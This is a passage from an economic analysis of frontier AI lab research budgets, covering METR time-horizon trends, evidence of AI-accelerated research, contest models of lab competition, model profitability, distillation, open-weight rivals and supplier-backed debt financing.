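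The group then built longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. On this measure, capability had not levelled off by November 2026.

However, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks have to be ones a computer can score, that they rarely include penalties for mistakes, and that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. A biased sample would affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If the people METR hired were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The choice of tasks matters more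 for the growth rate, because progress may be faster on work that a computer can score.

METR's own results support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the November update. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and when models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

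According to a Russian news summary of figures published by OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's AI agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents handled 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the coding for systems that run and serve models.

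A curve like METR's, fitted roughly to those four success rates, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours by the autumn. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the horizon is much shorter than 27 hours. The 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, barely grows over the same period, from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is shaky because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the data, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. By Naam's calculation, those forecasts imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

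AI is therefore still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but its reliability in real research is improving more slowly. A lab that wants to sell AI workers needs them to be reliable.

### How much of the growth comes from AI itself

If AI systems do more of the research, a lab could get more capability from the same budget. Three labs have released conflicting evidence on this.

METR's strongest evidence comes from the 11 weeks its researchers spent at Anthropic in 2026. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought Anthropic's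 use of AI in research probably explained most of the speed-up. It saw no strong diminishing returns, but warned that it might have missed important bottlenecks.

The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the matter because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

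Even if METR is right, the speed-up cost money. Training compute is only part of research spending. Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use, which includes the AI that helped with the research, rose nearly fivefold in a year. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026 at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. At October's rate, that is about $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

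By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

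Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, then gave AI more credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may be what keeps the index rising steadily. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it rests on a measured trend and the interview gives only a judgement. Neither shows how much DeepMind would have achieved without AI.

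OpenAI's figures fall in between. According to the Russian summary, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far from double. Most of OpenAI's researchers also credited people with the main ideas behind its latest models.

Public competitions, such as those to train a small model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, offer a further check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable speed-up in the records for such algorithms by August, even though AI had contributed to two of them. It did find a clear change in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Small public contests may not reflect what a lab can do with thousands of agents and its own chips, but they are evidence that AI had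 not yet made algorithms improve faster everywhere.

### A worked estimate of the return

These measurements allow a rough calculation. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings a year, which multiplies the time horizon by about ten. Suppose research spending triples over the same year. If the horizon H grows as a power of spending S, then H is proportional to Sʳ, and r measures the return:

r = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1

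Each 1% of additional spending therefore goes with about 2% more time horizon. If spending grew fivefold, as Anthropic's research costs did, r would be 1.4, and if it only doubled, r would be 3.3. The estimate also depends on the starting point. METR measured a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Growing from there to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months and an r of 1.8, although the tasks changed over that period.

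A return of 2 is probably too high, mainly because it attributes all of the year's progress to spending. Some progress would have come even if no lab had raised its budget, because chips improved and labs borrowed ideas that academics and rivals had published. Discoveries from a lab's own experiments do belong in the return, and Epoch AI points to evidence that better algorithms depend on growing compute. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the amount of progress that would have come anyway, assuming in every row that the horizon grows tenfold in a year when spending triples.

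| Yearly growth in time horizon if spending had stayed flat | Extra time horizon per 1% of extra spending | Yearly growth if spending rose by only 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 1.5% | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.1% | 3.7 times |
| 5 times | 0.6% | 5.6 times |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The last column shows what would happen if research spending levelled off, which here means growing at 20%. In the top row progress would nearly stop, and in the bottom row the labs would lose a little under half of their yearly gain.

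Better models can also lead to more research spending, because they bring in revenue and investment that pay for it. Spending and capability would then rise together even if each dollar improved the models only modestly.

The choice of tests inflates the estimate too. Labs have aimed their reinforcement learning at programming and mathematics, and METR's tasks come largely from software. A horizon based on judgement, or on 80% success inside OpenAI, would give a much lower return. Task length also doesn't measure value. A model that can do a 20-hour task may be worth far more than twice as much as one that can do a 10-hour task if finishing a job without help takes 20 hours, or it may be worth hardly any more.

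Revenue is closer to what a lab considers when it sets a budget. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while its compute spending grew fourfold, so 1% more spending went with roughly 1.7% more revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold while its compute spending grew threefold, so 1% more spending went with between 1% and 1.3% more revenue. These figures also don't separate cause from effect, and they include the compute that serves customers, which has to grow as sales do. They still show no fall in revenue per added dollar up to early 2026.

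### What a true plateau would look like

In a true plateau, the time horizon would take longer to double while research compute kept multiplying. If compute tripled every year and the time horizon took a year to double, r would fall from 2.1 to 0.6. If the time horizon took two years to double, r would fall to 0.3. Compute is a better measure than dollars here because a chip shortage raises prices, and a lab that pays three times as much for the same machines should not expect a better model.

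The slowdown would also have to appear on tests with plenty of unsolved tasks, and at several labs, since one lab can have a bad training run. It would have to last for more than one generation of models, so that the labs had time to try shifting their spending as they did in 2024. The 2024 reports may have met the condition of covering several labs, but they met none of the others.

The clearest evidence would come from a lab that trained two models at the same time with the same methods, gave one several times the compute of the other, and compared them on real work. Labs rarely publish such comparisons. The nearest public substitute is DeepMind's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon, which supports continued returns because the lab spent more and the model beat the trend. But this is only one model, and DeepMind changed its organisation as well as its compute.

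## Working out how much a lab would choose to spend

A lab that can improve its models by spending more has reason to do so only if the improvement brings in more money than it costs. That depends on how much customers would pay and on what rival labs do. Simple formulas can show what would have to change for a lab's budget to stop growing, though they can't predict the budget itself.

### A lab without rivals

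Suppose a lab releases one model a year, and the model is worth this much to it:

value = b × M × ln R

M is the amount customers would spend on AI in a year and R is the lab's research spending, both in billions of dollars. b measures how strongly sales respond to research, and ln is the natural logarithm. As in the scaling laws, each doubling of R brings the same gain, 0.69 × b × M.

If serving customers cost nothing, profit would be the value minus R. One more dollar of research adds b × M ÷ R dollars of value, so the lab should keep spending until that ratio falls to one, which happens when

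R = b × M

With a market of $200 billion and a b of 0.2, the best budget is $40 billion.

| Research spending ($ billion) | Value of the model ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 82 |
| 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 40 | 148 | 108 |
| 60 | 164 | 104 |
| 80 | 175 | 95 |

Raising spending from $20 billion to $40 billion adds $28 billion of value for an extra $20 billion. Doubling it again adds another $28 billion but costs an extra $40 billion. But profit changes little near its peak. A lab that spends $60 billion instead of $40 billion gives up less than 4% of its profit, so even a mild fear of rivals could push its spending well above the most profitable level.

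If b stays the same, the budget grows exactly as fast as the market, so if the market triples, the budget triples too. If the market grows 15% a year, so does the budget, which would count as levelling off even if research worked as well as ever. For the budget to outgrow the market, b would have to rise, meaning that better models would have to bring in more of the money available.

The logarithm is an assumption, and recent revenue doesn't obviously fit it. At Anthropic, 1% more compute spending has gone with about 1.7% more revenue. If research alone caused that growth and the pattern lasted, each increase in spending would pay for itself, so there would be no best budget and the lab should spend as much as it could raise.

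The reasoning also works backwards, from a lab's budget to the returns that would justify it. At the best budget, the last dollar of research brings in one dollar of gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers). It follows that

research share = gross margin × e

where e is the percentage by which revenue rises when research spending rises 1%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a gross margin of about 85% and spent about 60% of its revenue on research, which makes sense if e is about 0.7. OpenAI spent about 145% of its revenue on research in 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, cite a gross margin of 33% for that year, so e would have to be about 4.4. That is far above any estimate of current returns. OpenAI was presumably paying for a market it expected to exist years later.

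### Adding rivals

A lab with rivals also spends money to take business from them. Economists often model this as a contest in which each lab's chance of winning a prize V equals its share of everyone's spending. If a lab spends x and its rivals together spend X, its expected profit is V × x ÷ (x + X) − x. Profit is highest when

x = √(V × X) − X

If all n labs are equal, X is (n − 1) times x, and the formula becomes

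x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

The website Missing Chapters works this through for a $100 prize. Two players spend $25 each, and a hundred players spend $99 between them, almost the whole prize. For a prize of $500 billion, the results are:

| Labs | Each lab spends ($ billion) | All labs spend ($ billion) | Expected profit per lab ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| 3 | 111 | 333 | 56 |
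| 4 | 94 | 375 | 31 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 20 |

If two of five labs merged, or one dropped out, total spending would fall by only 6%, and each remaining lab would spend more. Deeper consolidation would have a larger effect. Suppose the prize grows 30% a year while the number of labs falls from five to three after one year and to two after the next. Total spending would level off, going from $400 billion to $433 billion and then $423 billion. Each surviving lab's budget would still rise from $80 billion to $211 billion.

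An agreement to slow would be profitable but hard to keep. If all five labs halved their budgets to $40 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of the prize, and its expected profit would rise from $20 billion to $60 billion. But any one lab could then raise its expected profit to $94 billion by breaking the agreement and spending $123 billion. Slowing alone would be worse. If one lab cut its budget to $40 billion, the other four would raise theirs to about $87 billion each, and the total would fall by only 3%. One would expect a company in this position to be reluctant to slow down by itself, as Anthropic is.

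The contest formula leaves out time, which older work on patent races includes. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for its research upfront, and a bigger investment gives it a better chance of a breakthrough at any moment. The first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. As more firms join, each spends less, but the breakthrough still comes sooner. Firms spend more than is best for society, because each ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning.

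Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and reversed the finding about individual budgets. They assume that firms pay most of the cost as a running expense that ends when any firm wins. More rivals shorten the race, so a high rate of spending costs less in total, and each firm chooses a higher rate.

AI labs have both kinds of cost. Anthropic's fixed minimum payments to its cloud suppliers are close to Loury's assumption, while its deal with SpaceXAI, which it can leave at short notice, is closer to Lee and Wilde's. So economic theory does not settle whether the remaining labs would each spend more or less if a rival left. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, even found that total research stays the same however many firms there are, in a model where each firm can run several projects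 aimed at the same innovation.

The economist Li Gan applies a contest of this kind to frontier labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. Each lab bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds, but keeps the advantage of arriving early. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research. The share rises to 50% with three labs and to 95%, the most the model allows, with four or five.

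Those percentages are weak evidence about real budgets, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would put 50% of their compute into research. The model is more useful for showing that the amount of research labs do may depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If arriving first mattered half as much, the three labs would put only 8% of their compute into research, and if it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95%.

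### Why a lab stops short of spending everything

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why a company that expected AGI within a few years did not buy as much compute as it could. Amodei's explanation is in the transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei's argument starts from the premise that research spending has logarithmic returns. He imagined a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training. The other half serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Raising the training share to 70% would give the lab only 1.4 times the compute for its next model. Amodei said the extra $20 billion would probably do more good spent on serving customers or on better engineers.

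The formula for a lab without rivals only narrowly supports Amodei's argument. If $50 billion is the best budget, the next $20 billion adds 50 × ln 1.4, or $16.8 billion, of value, so the lab loses about $3 billion by spending it. The argument is much stronger if customers are waiting for the chips, because in his example $20 billion of compute can support $60 billion of revenue. His argument therefore depends more on unmet demand than on diminishing returns, and is weaker when demand falls.

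A lab has to divide its compute between training and serving customers, because without revenue it would lose its investors and suppliers, and without training it would lose its customers to newer models. Amodei took 50% as a round number for the training share and said it would vary. Anthropic's accounts suggest a higher figure. Gan (2026) calculated in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users and staff, so the research share was lower, but it was probably still above half.

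Labs also don't fully control the split, because they order compute a year or two ahead and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. According to Amodei, a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. A profitable year with little research may only mean that demand was higher than the lab expected.

### Why buying too early means bankruptcy

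Amodei also argued that a lab has to commit to compute before it knows what its revenue will be. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to about $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. With fivefold growth, revenue would be about $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual compute cost.

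A lab that is right about AGI would still face this risk. Amodei thought AI systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners, his "country of geniuses in a data center", might be one to three years away. But he was much less sure how soon they would earn trillions of dollars, and thought it might take as long as five years after such systems arrived. Companies take time to adopt even software that is easy to install, and new drugs still have to be tested, manufactured and approved by regulators.

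An example with invented odds shows why average profit is the wrong guide to how much a lab should spend. Suppose a lab can buy $1 trillion of compute, enough to support $1.5 trillion of revenue, or $200 billion, enough to support $300 billion. There is a 70% chance that customers want at least $1.5 trillion of service and a 30% chance that they want only $300 billion. The large purchase makes $140 billion on average, and the small one makes $100 billion either way. But the large purchase has a 30% chance of losing $700 billion in a year, which could bankrupt the lab and leave it unable to try again.

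Patel replied that a lab that buys too little may lose the market. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Which of them is right depends on the size of the prize. In the two-lab contest with a $500 billion prize, a lab whose rival spends $125 billion should spend the same amount. If the rival spends $300 billion, the lab should spend only $87 billion, and if the rival spends $500 billion or more, it should drop out. With a $5 trillion prize, a lab whose rival spends $1 trillion should spend about $1.24 trillion. Patel had a prize of that kind in mind, since he put the world's wages at roughly $50 trillion a year. The formula leaves out when the prize pays out and whether the lab can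 survive until then, which is what Amodei's objection was about.

Labs inside large companies are less exposed to the danger of overspending. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Amodei's remarks with the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). Those companies can cover a mistake with profits from their other businesses, but Anthropic can't. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on use. Slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

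Amodei's caution has proved partly justified since February. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $67 billion a year, was ahead of the tenfold growth path. But revenue grew only about 45% from the previous quarter, a rate that would multiply it by 4.4 over a year. That is slightly below the fivefold growth he had described as ruinous for a company that bought computing power on the assumption of tenfold growth.

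Amodei also expects spending to level off eventually. Compute has been growing about threefold a year, and he doesn't think the economy can grow by more than 10% to 20% a year even with powerful AI. He said a lab would at some point spend roughly as much on its next model as on the current one. In the interview he placed that point after the arrival of his "country of geniuses", so he expects AGI to come first. But his reasoning about the economy would apply equally if AGI took longer than he expects.

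### Whether a model earns back its cost

A lab can make money on every model and still lose money every year. In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train, and in the following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made a profit of $2 billion, but the lab also spends $10 billion that year training its successor, so the company loses $7 billion. On this account, the losses come from growth and would disappear once training costs stopped rising.

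Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish costs for each model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything it sold during those four months. They first published their estimates in January 2026 and revised them on March 6, raising the cost of serving customers and lowering the cost of sales and marketing. The revised figures are:

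| Item | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Revenue while GPT-5 was the main model | 6 |
| Compute to serve paying and free users | 4 |
| Staff who ran and supported the products | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research in the four months before release | About 5 |

OpenAI made a gross profit of about $2 billion on GPT-5, or 30% of revenue, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, it roughly broke even before any research spending. The gross profit was less than half of what OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed about six more months to earn back the rest, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months of GPT-5's release.

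The research figure depends on a judgement about when GPT-5's development began. Sevilla and colleagues started the count after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025. This left out older work that GPT-5 drew on, but they also counted the full cost of research that may have helped later models. They then checked whether GPT-5.2, released in December, changed the result. By March, the models released from August onward had made about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion spent on research, though another three months of sales might have closed the gap.

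OpenAI's leaked accounts make the result look worse. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but the audited figure was about $19 billion. If their estimate for the four months before GPT-5 was too low by the same proportion, those months cost nearly $7 billion.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 look much better. In the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving paying customers by $13.9 billion. After subtracting the $3.2 billion it spent on sales and partnerships and up to $0.64 billion for serving free users, about $10 billion remained. That is more than the $4 billion to $8 billion it spent on research in all of 2025. Anthropic's recent models have earned back their development costs, by roughly the same test that GPT-5 failed. OpenAI's losses on GPT-5 are therefore poor evidence that frontier research can't be profitable, although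 they do show how much the result depends on margins and on how long a model stays ahead.

### Short-lived leads

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept its lead for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

In the formula for a lab without rivals, the lab spends the same amount on research each year even if its models go out of date faster. If a model sells for half as long, the best budget for that model is half as large, but the lab needs twice as many models. With b × M at $40 billion a year, the lab spends $40 billion a year on research whether it releases one model annually or two. Its profit is $108 billion with one model a year, $80 billion with two and $52 billion with four. This assumes that each model starts from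 scratch, when in practice labs carry ideas and data from one to the next. Still, it suggests that short-lived leads cut profits well before they cut research budgets, so labs would need outside money sooner.

Anthropic has kept releasing models, and it says each new version of Claude has increased its sales. But a lab that relies on new models for sales can't easily stop developing them. If four-fifths of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, it could lose much of its income within a year of halting research.

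### Copying a rival's model

A rival can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. OpenAI reported a major case in 2026, and Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. The leading labs forbid this in their terms of service.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) examines when it is profitable to copy a leading firm's AI model. In the paper's analysis, the copier buys answers from the leader at the normal price and trains its own model on them. More answers improve the copy, with diminishing returns, but it never quite matches the original. The copier then sells at a lower price and takes the customers who care less about quality. Customers benefit from having a cheap and fairly good alternative. The leader earns some revenue from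 the copier's purchases but loses part of its market.

If the leader could detect copying reliably, a large enough penalty would stop it, though the leader could then charge monopoly prices. If it couldn't, Sen and colleagues suggest that the leader sell a cheap distilled version of its own model. If that version cost little to launch, it could drive the copier out or lead it to copy less. The analysis covers two firms and uses no market data, so it describes the incentives but doesn't measure how much revenue leaders have lost to copying.

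Copying also has technical limits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that developers now train frontier models largely by reinforcement learning, and that imitating the behaviour of such models works badly on long tasks. A model's intermediate working would be more useful to copy than its final answers. Labs slow down accounts that seem to be extracting answers automatically, and disrupt the networks that disguise where requests come from. Long tasks are also where an AI worker would be most valuable, so distillation may hurt labs most in the simpler parts of the market.

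Copying a frontier model costs far less than training one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Over the same period, the cost of matching the previous frontier, by distillation and further training of free models, falls towards $5 million. The leader would pay thousands of times as much as the follower and would have to recover the money from the minority of customers who need the best model. These are projections from a scenario. Followers' costs are also low only because someone else has paid for the frontier, so they would soon have less to copy if all the leaders cut back.

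### Cheap open-weight models

Labs that trail the leaders often give away open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

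Businesses are using more open-weight models. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) reports a September survey of 200 companies in which these models handled more than a third of the text that businesses process with AI, up from 23% a year earlier. The companies expected that share to reach 41% within another year. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's large customers, have also cut their use of Claude in favour of their own systems.

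These figures measure use. Revenue was divided differently, with Anthropic still receiving nearly two-thirds of what customers spent on Vercel. If the usage and spending figures cover the same period, customers there paid at least about twice as much per unit of text for closed models as for open ones. Vercel's customers are software developers, who may care more about quality than a company summarising its emails does.

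Amodei expects frontier AI to settle into three or four large firms, much like cloud computing, because a new entrant would need perhaps $100 billion and rare expertise. He also argues that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that labs could keep customers longer by specialising, or by building models that learn on the job and so become harder to replace. These are reasonable hopes, but a follower can get close for a few million dollars, so the high cost of entry protects labs only in the part of the market where being four months behind matters.

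In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings at once, that delay disappears, no lab can get ahead, and research falls from 50% of compute to 0.06%. That extreme result also depends on how much danger the model assumes, because when findings are shared at once, each lab counts the whole risk its research adds. But any delay before others catch up restores part of the incentive to do research. So a shrinking gap between closed and open models would be a stronger warning for research budgets than a rise in the share of text that open models process.

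### Falling prices

Competition has cut prices sharply. TechCentral.ie, citing the investment research firm Morningstar, reports that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

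The 97% fall in price threatens labs' revenue less than it seems to, because it measures the price of a constant quality of answer, and labs earn most of their money from newer and better models. If the fall applied to everything they sold, use would have to grow 34-fold to keep revenue level. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that total spending on AI would not shrink even if prices fell another 90%, as long as use kept growing at its current pace.

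In the formula R = b × M, falling prices matter only if they slow the growth of the market, M. Market growth of less than 20% a year means less than about 5% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in its disappointing third quarter. That was a steep slowdown from 145% the quarter before, and one company's sales are an imperfect measure of the market. Even so, growth would have to fall much further before weak demand alone gave the labs a reason to stop raising their research budgets.

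## Finding who will pay

Demand for AI is still growing fast enough to justify bigger research budgets, but a lab has to pay for research before the resulting model earns anything. OpenAI, for example, will probably pay out $25 billion to $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, and someone else has to supply the difference.

### Five sources of money

Revenue from customers is a lab's cheapest source of funding, because the lab owes them nothing beyond the service. This revenue grows when models improve and when more companies learn to use them. It stops growing when the market is saturated or when prices fall faster than use rises. Customers already cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs, including research.

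A lab can also sell shares, and it never has to repay the money. Buyers get a claim on future profits, so what they will pay depends on the profits they expect. Share sales stop when investors lower their expectations or existing owners think the price is too low.

Lenders gain nothing extra if a lab becomes ten times as valuable, so they care mainly about the risk of default. A lab can borrow more when it has steady revenue, long contracts or equipment that lenders could seize, and less when interest rates rise or lenders lose confidence. According to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October 2026, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

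Chipmakers and cloud companies profit when labs buy more computing, so they invest in labs or guarantee their debts. They offer more when their profits are high and when rivals are competing for the same customers, and less when their shareholders think they have taken on too much risk.

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI have a fifth source of funding, a parent company with other businesses. This money grows with the parent's profits, and the lab does not have to persuade new investors every year. It runs out when the parent is short of cash or its shareholders object to the cost.

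### How suppliers back a lab's debt

Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic shows how a lab can get tens of billions of dollars of equipment without buying it. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Investors led by Apollo, an investment firm, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal. That company buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

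The debt comes in three classes, and Broadcom, which develops and supplies the chips with Google, guarantees two of them.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the sale raised too little to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom would cover the shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

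The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% roughly measures how much lenders trusted Anthropic on its own. At the higher rate, the A2 class would cost about $660 million more a year in interest. Epoch AI points out that the difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

The B lenders' extra 2.75 percentage points of interest also imply rough odds of default. The lenders were wary of Anthropic but did not treat it as a company in trouble. If Anthropic defaulted early and the chips sold for less than $30 billion, the B lenders would probably lose everything. For a lender who expects to lose everything in a default, the extra interest makes up for a 2.5% chance of default each year, or about 12% over five years. Lenders also charge for bearing risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than this.

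However, the 8.5% rate applied to only 13% of the debt. Lenders might have demanded a much higher rate, or refused to lend, if Anthropic had tried to borrow the whole sum without a guarantee.

Lenders were also relying on Anthropic's future growth. Paying off the whole debt in five years would take lease payments of about $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025, but about an eighth of its annualized revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

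Anthropic also needed buildings for the chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even so, the $3.2 billion loan for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 debt. Epoch AI suggests that lenders charged more because construction could be delayed and Google's promise is limited.

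### When suppliers fund their own customers

Broadcom's guarantee helps pay for Broadcom's own products. Critics call this circular financing, and the best-known case is Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026) cites Bank of America's estimate that by August Nvidia had invested $70 billion in AI companies and provided $230 billion in financial guarantees. The guarantees include up to $105 billion for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI plans to lease.

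Suppliers can afford such deals partly because the chips cost them less to make than they charge. In an invented example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a $10 billion stake in the lab, but has spent only $4 billion in cash. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses its $4 billion, and its earlier sales will have made demand look stronger than it was.

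Guarantees are more dangerous because they cost nothing at first and come due when customers cannot pay, which is also when fewer companies want to buy chips. NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'* puts Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers at $390 billion, mostly for memory chips. In a slump, Nvidia could have to honor its guarantees and pay for parts it no longer needs while its sales are falling.

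Circular deals don't mean that all the demand is artificial. Revenue from customers covers Anthropic's current research, so that research does not depend on suppliers' money. The capacity the company plans to rent in later years depends on suppliers much more.

The suppliers' share of a deal can also be small. Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, about 5% of the planned total.

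### Whether financing is the limit

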